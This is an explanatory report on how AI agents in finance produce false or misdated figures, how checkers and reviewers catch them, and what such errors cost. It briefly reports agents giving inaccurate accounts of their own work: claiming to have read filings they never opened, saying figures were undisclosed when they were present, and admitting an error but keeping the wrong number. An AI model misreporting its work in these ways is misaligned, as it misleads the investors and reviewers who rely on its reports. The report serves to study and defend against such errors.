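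Models with higher returns did not always reason more soundly. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.84%, but had gaps in its reasoning at 68% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had gaps at 52%, the lowest rate of any model that traded, and lost 1.43%.

Newer models seem to have improved more at bookkeeping than at using evidence. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol on the same market data. None of its 96 trades had gaps in execution or in its account of its holdings, but 41 had gaps in cited or key facts.

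### Replaying the accounts without the flagged trades

Liu and colleagues also recalculated the accounts of the 12 models that had traded, leaving out the trades with gaps. They kept the timing and intended size of the other trades, but adjusted a trade if the account no longer had enough cash or shares for it. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of purchases and sales at random and repeated this 1,000 times.

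| Trades removed | Number | Average change in return, in percentage points | Average change with random removal | Middle 95% of random results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution gaps | 132 | +3.65 | +1.78 | −1.37 to +5.39 |
| Gaps in cited or key facts | 849 | +8.86 | +5.32 | −0.08 to +11.26 |
| Account or continuity gaps | 225 | +6.11 | +4.09 | +0.12 to +8.32 |
| Any gap | 948 | +7.65 | +4.89 | −0.89 to +11.11 |

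Removing trades with poor evidence raised the agents' returns by almost nine percentage points, but removing trades at random produced 60% of that gain, and all four results fall within the range of the random ones. About two-thirds of the 849 trades were sales, so removing them made the agents hold shares for longer, which happened to raise returns in these four months. The filter for cited and key facts looked better on some risk-adjusted measures, but only the one that compares return with the largest fall in the account's value remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

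In a replay of GPT-6 Sol's account, removing its 41 flagged trades raised its return from 4.85% to 38.28% but also increased its largest fall from 8% to 15%. Of those trades, 28 were sales, and their removal prevented another 22 orders from going through. Removing only the 36 trades with confirmed gaps raised the return by 23.91 points, and one stock, the chipmaker Montage Technology, accounted for more than the entire increase.

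Removing a trade doesn't show what the agent would have done with better information. The reason given in its report may not have led to the trade, and an agent that had considered the missing loss might have bought the share anyway. A more direct test would be to repeat each flagged decision with the false fact corrected or the missing one added, and record whether the agent places a different order.

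## How can false and misdated claims be caught before anyone acts on them?

A program can check an agent's figures against a company's filings and recalculate its ratios. These checks stop nearly all false numbers when the filing contains the answer in machine-readable form, but they also stop some correct ones. Explanations, trends and events are harder to check.

### One checker and 1,000 claims

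Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All claims | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The checker flags about 92 claims, only about half of which are false. Five false claims pass, but the share of false claims among those a reader sees still falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If errors are independent, the chance that a report with 20 claims contains at least one false claim drops from 64% to about 10%.

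When false claims are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If only 15 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would flag about 63 claims, and only 13 or 14 of those would be false.

Rates this low are realistic. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) used four agents to write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official documents. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the documents. The documents contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

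Errors also cluster within memos. The GPT-5.5 agent made about 63 claims per memo, and the documents contradicted 1.77% of them. If the errors were independent, about 68% of memos would contain at least one. The actual share was 37%, because memos with any contradicted claim had three on average. A reviewer who finds one false claim should check the rest of that memo more closely.

### Looking up each figure

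To look up a claim, a program has to separate it from the surrounding text and record what the number describes. For the invented company's 2025 earnings, the record would contain the company, the measure (earnings per share), the period (January to December 2025), the unit (dollars per share) and the publication date (February 2026). The program then compares the agent's number with the number stored under the same description. An agent that reports 2.50 for 2025 fails this check, even if the annual report also shows 2.50 as the result for 2024.

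Many US filings make this easier because companies tag their figures in a format called XBRL, which links each number to an accounting concept, a period and a unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker built on these tags. A language model reads the question and proposes the figures and formula needed to answer it. Ordinary code then fetches the filed figures. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the agent's answer. A program called a solver tests whether the filed figures, the formula and the answer can all be true together, allowing for rounding. If a figure or formula is missing, the checker makes no decision.

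Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to questions from three datasets. In all 18 combinations, it accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong, but it also rejected correct ones. According to the published counts, GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions in one dataset correctly, and VeriFin rejected the three wrong answers along with 37 correct ones. More than nine in ten of its rejections in that case were therefore mistaken.

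That dataset suited the checker because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same tagged relationships that VeriFin uses. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an older test with more varied questions, VeriFin made no decision about 20 of GPT-5.5's answers. Some of its false alarms came from its own date errors. In one case, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026.

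Guan and colleagues extended this approach in FinVerify, which also checks publication dates, whether figures are comparable, and whether the agent used the right definition. It accepts an answer only if every relevant check passes. They tested it on 357 multi-step agent answers, 190 of them wrong, and compared it with a language model that read each answer and the agent's full record.

| | Language-model judge | FinVerify |
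|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 190 | 21 of 190 |
| Correct answers accepted | 155 of 167 | 69 of 167 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 56.4% | 76.7% |

FinVerify held back 89% of the wrong answers, close to the 90% in the example above. But it also held back 59% of the correct ones, far more than the example's 5%. An analyst would have to review those answers or do without them.

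The comparison favors FinVerify because it could read filing tables that the judge could not, and because Guan and colleagues designed its checks after studying the same 190 wrong answers. They don't report results for each check, so it is unclear how much the date check contributed.

### Why a citation is not proof

A citation shows where a number appears, but the number may describe something other than what the agent claims. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call this error "right number, wrong account". They asked three agents 540 questions about SEC filings, including how many shares of the games publisher Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing gives that number for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

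A cited source can also contain the right number for the wrong period. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave $7,832 million as Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year at the end of fiscal 2026. That number came from a first-quarter report, and the year-end figure was $9,227 million. A reader who followed the citation would find the same company, measure and number, and could catch the error only by checking the date of the balance sheet.

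Zhu and colleagues therefore checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it described what the agent said it did.

| Agent | Number matches the source | Description is correct | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% gave the right number but described it wrongly, so searching for the number would have missed most of the errors. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult and concerned fund holdings or executives' deferred pay. On ordinary financial statements, the rates in the last column were only 1.8%, 0.7% and 5.4%.

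Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of error in the checking program while examining claims from Claude that it had rejected. After they fixed these errors, the share of Claude's claims that the program counted as having a correct description rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of 360 claims from all three agents. The analyst's judgments imply that about 20% of the claims the program still rejected for a wrong description had a correct one, and that about 5% of the claims it passed had a wrong description.

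### Recalculating ratios and totals

Code can recalculate every ratio, growth rate and total from the figures that the agent used. This reliably catches arithmetic mistakes, but those caused only two of the 190 wrong answers that Guan and colleagues studied. Repeating a calculation can also confirm a wrong result. To determine how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was, one agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The correct divisor was the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both figures, and its division was correct.

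A more useful program chooses the figures and the formula independently of the agent. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that divided a company's 2023 total into three categories with shares of 60.7%, 36.8% and 2.5%. These shares add up to 100%, so they would pass a check of the sum, but dividing the amounts in the cited table by their total gives 64.3%, 30.8% and 4.9%.

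Code should do the calculations that check whether figures are consistent, because language models can be poor at finding inconsistencies. *AUDITFLOW* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the best model was only 13.86% accurate at checking whether numbers in XBRL filings were consistent.

### Asking a second model

Many claims can't be checked by looking up a tagged figure. An agent may write that margins fell because of higher shipping costs, or that management expects demand to recover. A second model can read the source and judge whether it supports the claim.

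PHANTOM, a test for this kind of checker, pairs each question about SEC filings with one faithful and one false answer. It surrounds the relevant passage with up to 30,000 tokens of other filing text, and detection gets worse as the text gets longer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) used PHANTOM to find which errors a language-model detector misses. A model wrote nine kinds of false answers, and a separate check confirmed that 3,654 of them were false.

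The detector missed 6.8% of the answers with wrong numbers and 11.1% of those with wrong dates, though the date figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives perfect accuracy for dates. The detector also missed 26.4% of unsupported conclusions, 38.2% of reasoning errors and 46.8% of the false answers written in PHANTOM's own style. A model is therefore better at catching a changed number than a faulty explanation, although other checks help least with explanations.

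The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, but about 89% of the answers were false, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored higher. The published counts imply that the detector caught about 78% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy to 95.6% with new instructions, but the revised detector had access to the correct answer, which no checker has in practice.

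PHANTOM also contains a shortcut, because a detector could score well by flagging long answers as false. The false answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. A newer test, *K-FinHallu* (2026), covers multi-turn Korean financial conversations, where a model can make a false claim because it fails to track what an earlier question referred to.

Models used as judges are much stricter on some tasks than on others. On TAT-DQA, a set of questions about financial reports, a judge in Hall and colleagues' study accepted 31 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and, based on the published rates, caught hardly any. On the 600 questions built from tagged filings, Guan and colleagues' judge rejected 247 of roughly 500 correct answers. A firm therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure from another task and has to test the judge on the kind of claims it will check.

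### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when the same question is repeated. If it assigns equal probability to 161 revenue figures for a small company, as in the earlier example, the chance that five independent answers agree is about one in 670 million. Disagreement is therefore a good sign that the model is guessing. The program counting disagreements has to treat $48.3 million and $48,300,000 as the same answer.

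Asking an agent the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. An agent that misunderstands how a database labels fiscal years will request the wrong year all five times and get the same real figure for the wrong year. Different models can also make the same mistake. In Aggarwal's test of price forecasts, 12 models mostly agreed with each other and were wrong more often than right.

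Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can make an error more likely. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving an old revenue figure and a 30% chance of giving the corrected one. With five independent attempts, a majority vote would choose the old figure 84% of the time. Both figures would appear at least once 83% of the time, which would alert a reviewer who saw all five answers.

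Hall and colleagues tested a related method, VerifierFC, in which GPT-4o-mini writes ten separate lines of reasoning about a claim and another model picks the one with the highest score. When it checked an older model's (Qwen3-30B's) answers to the 600 filing questions, VerifierFC reached a decision in only 29% of cases and still accepted 27 wrong answers. VeriFin reached a decision in almost all cases and accepted no wrong answers. VerifierFC chooses between arguments instead of measuring disagreement, so this result doesn't show how well disagreement works as a warning.

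### Later export-control news in an answer about fiscal 2025

A date check has to compare the period a figure covers with the period in the question, and the source's publication date with the date of the decision. FinVerify rejects answers that cite a document published after the decision date. This keeps later documents out of a backtest, but it doesn't stop the model from using later knowledge it has memorized.

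The program also has to check whether the company has replaced a figure since publishing it. In April 2026, the invented company's guidance of 3.60 would pass both of these checks, because it covers 2026 and the company published it in February, but the company replaced it with 3.20 in March. Zhu and colleagues' test requires that no later filing has replaced the cited one.

Narrative answers are harder because they may combine several periods. Ma and colleagues' system, FinSkillOps, answers questions about SEC filings with a group of agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2. One question asked how NVIDIA described the impact of export controls on its Chinese data center business in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. The filing described products that did not require an export license. It also reported that data center revenue in China had grown, but that China's share of all data center revenue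 remained far below its level before the October 2023 controls.

The system had retrieved documents from both periods but instead wrote about later restrictions on NVIDIA's H20 chip and the resulting charges in fiscal 2026. A model that graded the answer found that it didn't contradict the reference answer but omitted important points, and rated it "partial". A check that looked only for false statements could have passed it.

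Ma and colleagues address such failures with "skills", written instructions that the system adds to its prompts under certain conditions. The skill for this case applies when a question names a fiscal year and retrieved documents from different periods conflict. The model should then prefer evidence from the matching period and send the answer for review if later events would change it. With the skill, the answer included all four expected points. An investor deciding whether to buy NVIDIA shares would still want to know about the H20 restrictions, so the best answer might describe fiscal 2025 and list later events separately.

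Ma and colleagues removed four skills one at a time, and a later version of this skill had the largest effect. Without it, the average score on 114 questions fell from 4.55 to 4.21, where a correct answer earns 5 points and a partial one 3. The skill was active for 31 questions. If its whole effect came from those, it raised the score on them by an average of about 1.25 points.

New instructions can also make correct answers wrong. Before adding a skill, FinSkillOps tests whether it improves the kind of answer that failed, preserves a protected set of correct answers, and stays inactive on unrelated questions. In a study with 12 rounds of updates, only six of 33 proposed skills passed. One rejected skill stopped the system from adding up table rows when it needed to.

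Over the 12 rounds, the share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5% on 200 questions. The researchers also changed how the system chose skills and diagnosed errors during the study, so the skills may not explain the whole improvement. They looked at results on the same 200 questions after every round, and no financial expert reviewed the new skills. The NVIDIA case shows how the error arises and how an instruction can correct it, but not how often the skill would work on new filings.

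### Linking claims to recorded actions

An agent's software can record every search, file, calculation and output. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns this record into a map that a reviewer can follow backward from a conclusion to its evidence. The lowest level of the map holds exact copies of messages, commands and results. A model then groups these records into steps and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

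With such a map, a reviewer could trace the recommendation based on the false price-earnings ratio of 10 back to the division, and then to the price of $30 in a table of year-end prices. The reviewer would see the date that the summary left out. A record can also expose an invented action, for example if an agent claims to have read the latest quarterly report but never opened it.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two tasks that GPT-5.5 completed, an analysis of air-quality data and an addition to a software library. In the software task, the agent reported that its tests had passed. The map showed that the agent had fixed one special case only after the first successful run, and it identified the later test that covered the fix, so a reviewer could see what each test had checked.

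Neither task was financial, and the researchers didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster. The model that draws the links can also make mistakes, so LEDGER keeps the original records available. A correct link proves only that the agent used a document, which may still not support the claim.

### Letting the agent decline

An agent that is allowed to answer "not available" has less reason to invent a figure, especially if its training and tests reward it for declining when unsure. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declined to provide about 17% and 18% of the requested values. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined only 3% and made more errors in the values it gave. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that declining more often caused the lower error rates.

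Some of these refusals were correct because the company had not reported the value. But a claim that a figure was "not disclosed" can also be false. In 132 of the 402 contradicted claims in Luo and colleagues' study, the GPT-5.5 agent said a figure was missing when the documents contained it. In one memo on the retailer Home Depot, the agent stated in three places that the company had not disclosed growth in comparable sales (sales at established stores), although the earnings release showed an increase of 0.8%.

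When an agent declines to give a figure, a program should search the filing for it. In trading, declining to buy without a reliable price is usually safe, but declining to sell leaves the investor with a position that may be losing money. The firm has to decide in advance what happens when the agent declines, such as holding the position or alerting a trader.

### What human reviewers catch

People have to settle the claims that programs flag or cannot resolve. In Luo and colleagues' memos, the checker could not verify 5% to 11% of the claims from the documents. Together with the contradicted claims, that makes four to six claims per memo, out of an average of 48 to 63. Reviewing them is manageable, but it would leave out the 27% to 42% of claims that the checker could only partly confirm.

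Including the unverified claims is important because date errors often end up among them. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found events from after the reporting period stated as established facts. The documents for that period could not contradict these statements, so the checker risked labeling them "unverified" instead of false, even when a memo's whole outlook depended on them.

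Expert reviewers agreed that 188 of 200 claims Luo and colleagues' program had labeled as contradicted were in fact contradicted. Most of the disagreements concerned the reporting period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was too weak to prove a contradiction. The paper also describes an audit of claims that the program had verified, but it contains placeholders instead of results, so readers can't tell how many false claims the program passed.

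These audits are weak evidence of how well people catch errors during normal reading. The auditors had one claim and the relevant documents, while an analyst with a finished memo must decide which of 60 claims to check. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which professionals concentrated on the parts of AI output that signaled low confidence. Readers who do this may overlook a false figure in a confident, well-written sentence.

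A checker's verdict can also influence the reviewer. The analyst in Zhu and colleagues' review could see labels from two language models, and the researchers warn that these may have affected some judgments. In the example with 1,000 claims, if a reviewer clears one in five of the 45 false claims the checker flagged, nine more get through, for a total of 14. A firm can estimate this rate by adding known errors to some reports and counting how many its reviewers miss.

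### Checks before an order

Software can usually compare dates, look up a stored figure or repeat a division in well under a second. Another model typically takes seconds to check a claim, and a person takes minutes or longer. Asking an agent the same question five times uses more computation, though the attempts can run at the same time. These times are rough estimates and depend on the system.

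An agent that trades once a day can wait for all of these checks. One that reacts to news within seconds doesn't have time, but it can use figures that the firm has already checked. Earnings and guidance change only a few times a year, so a program can verify them when the company publishes them. The agent's price, its time stamp and the order size are then all that's left to check just before it trades.

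The table shows how each method would handle the claim that the invented company trades at 10 times earnings. The agent used the correct 2025 earnings of $3, but used the $30 share price from the end of 2024 instead of today's $45.

| Check | Result | Possible before an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the sources for both numbers | Passes, because the sources contain 3 and 30 | Yes |
| Repeat the division | Passes, because 30 / 3 = 10 | Yes |
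| Compare the date of the price with today's | Fails | Yes |
| Ask a second model | Fails only if the model receives the date and notices the problem | If the order can wait several seconds |
| Ask the agent five times | Passes if the agent uses the same price every time | If the order can wait several seconds |
| Follow the recorded actions | Leads a reviewer to a price from the end of 2024 | If the order can wait for a person |
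| Ask a person to approve the trade | Fails if the person looks up the current price | If the order can wait for a person |

The date comparison is fast and effective here. If the price has no date, the program should block the order and fetch the price again.

As a last resort, trading desks can also use the "kill switch" Shen describes, which halts automated trading when a system behaves erratically and smaller corrections have failed. It can limit the damage from a long series of bad orders, but it probably wouldn't stop a single order for 1,666 shares based on the wrong price, because an order of ordinary size doesn't look erratic.

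## What do these errors cost investors and firms?

In a ten-month live test by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, chatbots' stock picks beat the market by an average of 2.24% per month, and by 3.04% after a person corrected the chatbots' errors. The errors would be costly if they caused this difference of 0.80 percentage points per month, but ten months are too few to show that they did. A survey and several withdrawn reports suggest that false claims reach clients and the public, but none of them records a loss on a trade.

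### An order and a memo

An analyst who finds last year's share price in a memo can send a corrected version, and if nobody has acted on the memo, the only loss is the time spent fixing it. But an agent can't take back an order once it has gone through. In the earlier example, an agent used a price of $30 instead of $45 and bought 1,666 shares for $74,970. To undo the purchase, it has to sell the shares at the current market price. If the price has fallen by 5%, the loss is about $3,750, plus the cost of both trades. Exchanges can cancel some trades made at obviously wrong prices, but this agent paid the correct price and only its reason for buying was wrong.

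If the price had risen by 5% instead, the mistake would have earned about $3,750. A false figure in one agent's notes doesn't push the share price down. On average, a mistaken purchase at the market price may therefore lose little more than the trading costs and the profit a better investment would have made.

The losses are more one-sided when someone else can choose whether to trade with the agent. Suppose a bank's agent sells options to clients and calculates its quotes from yesterday's share price. Clients will accept the quotes that are too low and ignore those that are too high, so the bank loses money on the low quotes with no gains from the high ones to offset it.

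Borrowing multiplies the loss. An investor who puts up $50,000 and borrows another $50,000 loses 10% of their own money when the shares fall by 5%. With $150,000 of borrowed money, the loss is 20%, and the lender may force a sale before the price recovers. Borrowing multiplies gains too, so apart from the interest, it doesn't make an average trade worse. But one bad trade with borrowed money can wipe out an account before later profits make up for it.

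Errors can also do more damage if many firms use the same model. If 1,000 investors run agents that make independent mistakes in 4% of their trades, about 40 of them trade on a false figure at any one time, and some buy while others sell. If all 1,000 use the same model and database, one confusing fiscal-year label could lead them all to buy the same share. Their purchases would push the price up and their later sales would push it down, so they would lose money even if the share's value never changed.

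This argument describes a possible effect that hasn't been measured. Aggarwal's test of price forecasts supports one part of the argument, since 12 different models agreed with each other in 90% of cases. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but that figure doesn't show how many rely on the same model.

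### Two-thirds of a small profit

Suppose a strategy earns an average of 0.30% per trade when all its figures are right. Traders call this its edge. Now suppose that 4% of its trades rest on a false figure, and that each of these returns 5 percentage points less, on average, than it would have with the right one. The cost per trade is

0.04 × 5% = 0.20%

which is two-thirds of the edge. Over 1,000 trades of $10,000 each, the strategy would have earned $30,000 without errors. The 40 bad trades cost $500 each, or $20,000 in total, and leave a profit of $10,000.

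| Share of trades with a false figure | Cost per trade if each loses 1 point | If each loses 5 points | If each loses 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 4% | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 6% | 0.06% | 0.30% | 0.60% |

If each trade based on a false figure loses 5 points, the strategy stops making money when 6% of its trades are of this kind. The loss per bad trade is the hardest number to estimate. The replays of simulated accounts in *AStockArena* don't provide it, because removing the trades with gaps in their reasoning didn't clearly help more than removing trades at random. The edge is also uncertain. If knowledge of later events made an edge of 0.15% look like 0.30% in a backtest, the same errors would turn the strategy's profit into a loss.

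In the same example, a checker that blocks 90% of the bad trades and 5% of the good ones would raise the profit from $10,000 to about $25,500. But a checker as strict as FinVerify, which held back 89% of wrong answers and 59% of correct ones, would avoid about $16,700 in losses and give up about $17,000 in profits. It would increase profit only if someone reviewed the blocked trades and released the good ones.

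### Four chatbots and 35 Spanish companies

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk published the Spanish test in March 2026 as a working paper of the regulator, the CNMV. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main stock index. The chatbots used a scale from 0 to 1 to predict how well each share would do against the index over the coming month. They could search the web but didn't place orders.

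The researchers used three methods. In the first, they gave the chatbot a simple prompt to act as a financial manager and let it choose its own approach. In the second, they gave it a structured prompt with twelve weighted measures, such as the price-earnings ratio and revenue growth, and told it to use the most recent data and to give the date and source of the values in a sample table. In the third, a person went through the structured answers one by one and had the chatbot correct calculation mistakes, outdated data and misread ratios. The researchers call this third method "chain-of-thought reasoning", a term that usually means step-by-step work by a model without human help.

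The paper lists 22 types of error in four groups. These are some of its examples:

| Stage | What a chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of Amadeus IT Group |
| | Used a closing price of 18.40 that did not appear in the available data |
| Interpreting data | Treated a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign |
| | Inferred a ratio of 22 from a text that called the company "overvalued" |
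| | Combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros |
| Calculating | Reported a weighted score of 0.71 instead of 0.56 |
| | Replaced missing earnings with zero |
| Reviewing its own work | Admitted an error in a company's return on equity but kept using the wrong figure |
| | Gave every bank the same default score of 0.85 |

The checks on figures and dates described earlier would miss some of these errors. A chatbot that reads a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign can have the right price, earnings and date and still give a lower score to the shares it was instructed to prefer. The failed correction matters to anyone who relies on asking a model to check itself, because the chatbot acknowledged the error in its reply but left it in the score.

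Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk deliberately give no error rates because, they say, these depend heavily on the prompt, the model and chance, so their list shows what can go wrong but not how often. They report that errors became less common over the ten months, but without counts a reader can't tell by how much. Arithmetic improved, and the chatbots made up fewer figures and handled missing values better, although every group of errors still occurred in January 2026.

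### Returns before and after correction

Each month, a simulated portfolio bought the five shares with the highest scores and sold short the five with the lowest. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price falls. The excess return is the portfolio's return minus that of the IBEX 35, including dividends. The table shows averages for the four chatbots.

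| | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess return per month | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| t-statistic | 0.18 | 2.16 | 2.45 |
| Companies classified correctly | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

(One passage of the paper gives 0.25% for the simple prompt, but the results for the separate chatbots average 0.35%.)

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that chatbots can beat the market but need human oversight to do so reliably. It is hard to treat the 0.80 points that correction added as the cost of the errors alone, because the chatbots were right about slightly fewer companies after correction, by roughly 11 out of 1,400 predictions (last row of the table). The portfolios hold only the ten companies with the most extreme scores, so correction may have improved those scores in particular. A few lucky positions could also have produced the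 gain.

The timing may also favor the corrected portfolios. Their positions opened on the first trading day of the month, but according to a note in the paper, the corrections could continue after that day. An investor who finished correcting the scores on the third day could not have bought at the first day's prices. The researchers used only information from before the month began, according to the same note, but someone who had already seen a share rise or fall might have questioned some scores more closely than others. A fairer test would record the corrected scores before the market opened on the first trading day.

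Ten months is also a very short sample. The paper reports statistically significant results for all four chatbots after human correction, though DeepSeek's are significant only at the 10% level. It appears to use the thresholds for large samples, where a t-statistic of 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With ten observations, the threshold is 2.26. The t-statistics are also adjusted for correlation from one month to the next, and that adjustment is unreliable with so little data. The paper also reports each chatbot's average excess return divided by its volatility, and multiplying this ratio by √10 gives a simpler estimate of the t-statistic. By that estimate, only Gemini passes the 5% threshold, both with and without human correction.

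With the structured prompt, ChatGPT correctly classified between 12 and 25 of the 35 companies (34.3% to 71.4%), depending on the month. Someone tossing a coin for each company would get between 12 and 23 right in about 95% of months, and the range would be wider for real stocks because they tend to move together.

The paper mentions neither trading commissions nor fees for borrowing shares, so its returns appear to be before costs. If the long and short sides of the portfolio are each as large as the account, all positions change every month, and opening and closing a position costs a combined 0.15% of its value, trading would cost 0.30% of the account per month. That would take up most of the 0.35% return from the simple prompt but little of the 2.24%. Costs therefore matter most for the casual investor whom the simple prompt represents.

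Official filings may have prevented some of the errors that a person would otherwise have had to correct. The researchers gave three of the chatbots the previous month's filings and averaged the new scores with the earlier ones. For ChatGPT and Perplexity together, the published results imply that filings raised the monthly excess return from about −0.1% to 1.8% with the simple prompt and from 1.9% to 2.7% with the structured one. With human correction, the return fell from about 3.25% without filings to 2.9% with them. This pattern fits the idea that filings and correction fixed some of the same mistakes, but differences this size could easily be chance. DeepSeek did worse with filings, and the researchers found that it often failed to read the whole document.

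Returns were also higher in the second half of the test. DeepSeek's excess return without filings rose from 0.64% to 3.2% per month. Better models may be the reason, as Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk suggest, but each half covers only about five months, and returns do not measure how many errors the models made.

### Errors in documents for clients

There is less evidence from ordinary work. In September 2026, the software company Macabacus published a survey titled *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026). The title overstates the result, since the 62% believed that an error had reached either a client or a decision-maker inside the firm during the previous 12 months. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that the other 38% were confident that none had.

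Many of the 62% didn't know of a specific error and chose an answer along the lines of "probably, but no one noticed". The press release seems to report 46% of all respondents in this group, which would leave 16% who had something more definite in mind. Randall reads the 46% as a share of the 62%, which would leave about 33% of all respondents.

Macabacus sells software for preparing and checking financial models and presentations, so it gains if firms worry about errors. It released the survey on the same day it launched an AI tool that looks for mistakes in slides. Macabacus (2026) advertised this tool with the claim that as many as 62% of teams reported having sent clients an AI-generated error. The claim leaves out that respondents only believed this had happened, and that the recipients could have been internal readers instead of clients. Macabacus sent the survey to its own 75,000 users,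 and the announcement doesn't give the number who replied. The result is reasonable evidence that many bankers suspect such errors, but it doesn't measure how many documents contain one.

Firms also pay for checking AI output, even when no error reaches a client. According to Randall, 85% of the survey's respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. A team that sends 200 documents a year and pays analysts $100 per hour would spend $10,000 a year on half-hour checks. Some of that cost isn't due to AI, because a careful team would check its documents anyway.

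Senior staff seem less convinced by the results of AI-assisted work than the junior staff who produce them. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their work, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Only 23% of respondents had a full set of safeguards, which Macabacus defines as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a review process.

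### KPMG's false claim about UBS

A false claim can do damage months after it is published. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents. It described the Swiss bank UBS as using agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance, on a platform developed with Microsoft. UBS told the Financial Times that this was "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and the health service in Greater Manchester also disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026.

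GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, had found the errors. According to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the report's 45 citations accurately point to a real source. Another 28 have a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for, seven partly supported them, and 14 did not.

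The UBS citation, one of the five accurate ones, led to a real article about the bank's use of Microsoft's AI platform, but the article didn't describe AI agents. A reader who checked only whether the source existed would have accepted the claim.

The report also seems to contain date errors. It gave user numbers for the medical booking service Doctolib that appear to come from 2022. It also cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway company uses AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI.

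GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the four organizations' objections don't depend on its software. The cause of the errors is less certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* records the invented citations as an allegation. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG said it was investigating and that it expects staff to check AI output against independent sources.

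For eight months, an agent researching UBS could have found the claim in a report by KPMG, a well-known firm. An agent that repeated it would have cited its source correctly and invented nothing itself. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* notes that organizations often cite such reports to justify their positions. In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, GPTZero's chief executive calls false claims copied this way "secondary hallucinations". Deleting the report from KPMG's websites does not correct the documents that already repeat its claims.

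A flawed report can also cost a firm money directly. Deloitte gave a refund for a report in Australia after a researcher noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book that doesn't exist (Fortune, 2025).

None of these cases includes a documented loss on a trade. This is weak evidence about how often such losses happen, because they are hard to recognize. A share that falls after an agent buys it looks like an ordinary bad investment. Tracing the loss to a false figure would require a record of what the agent retrieved and good reason to think it would have acted differently with the right figure. Firms also have little reason to publish such a finding about themselves.

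### Who answers for a false figure

A US brokerage firm keeps its regulatory duties when it uses AI software. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms under the SEC's supervision, stated in a June 2024 notice that its rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it from another company. The standards for communications with the public are the same for text from a person and text from a program. If a broker's AI agent sends clients a note that gives last year's share price as the current price, the firm is responsible for the note as if an employee had written it.

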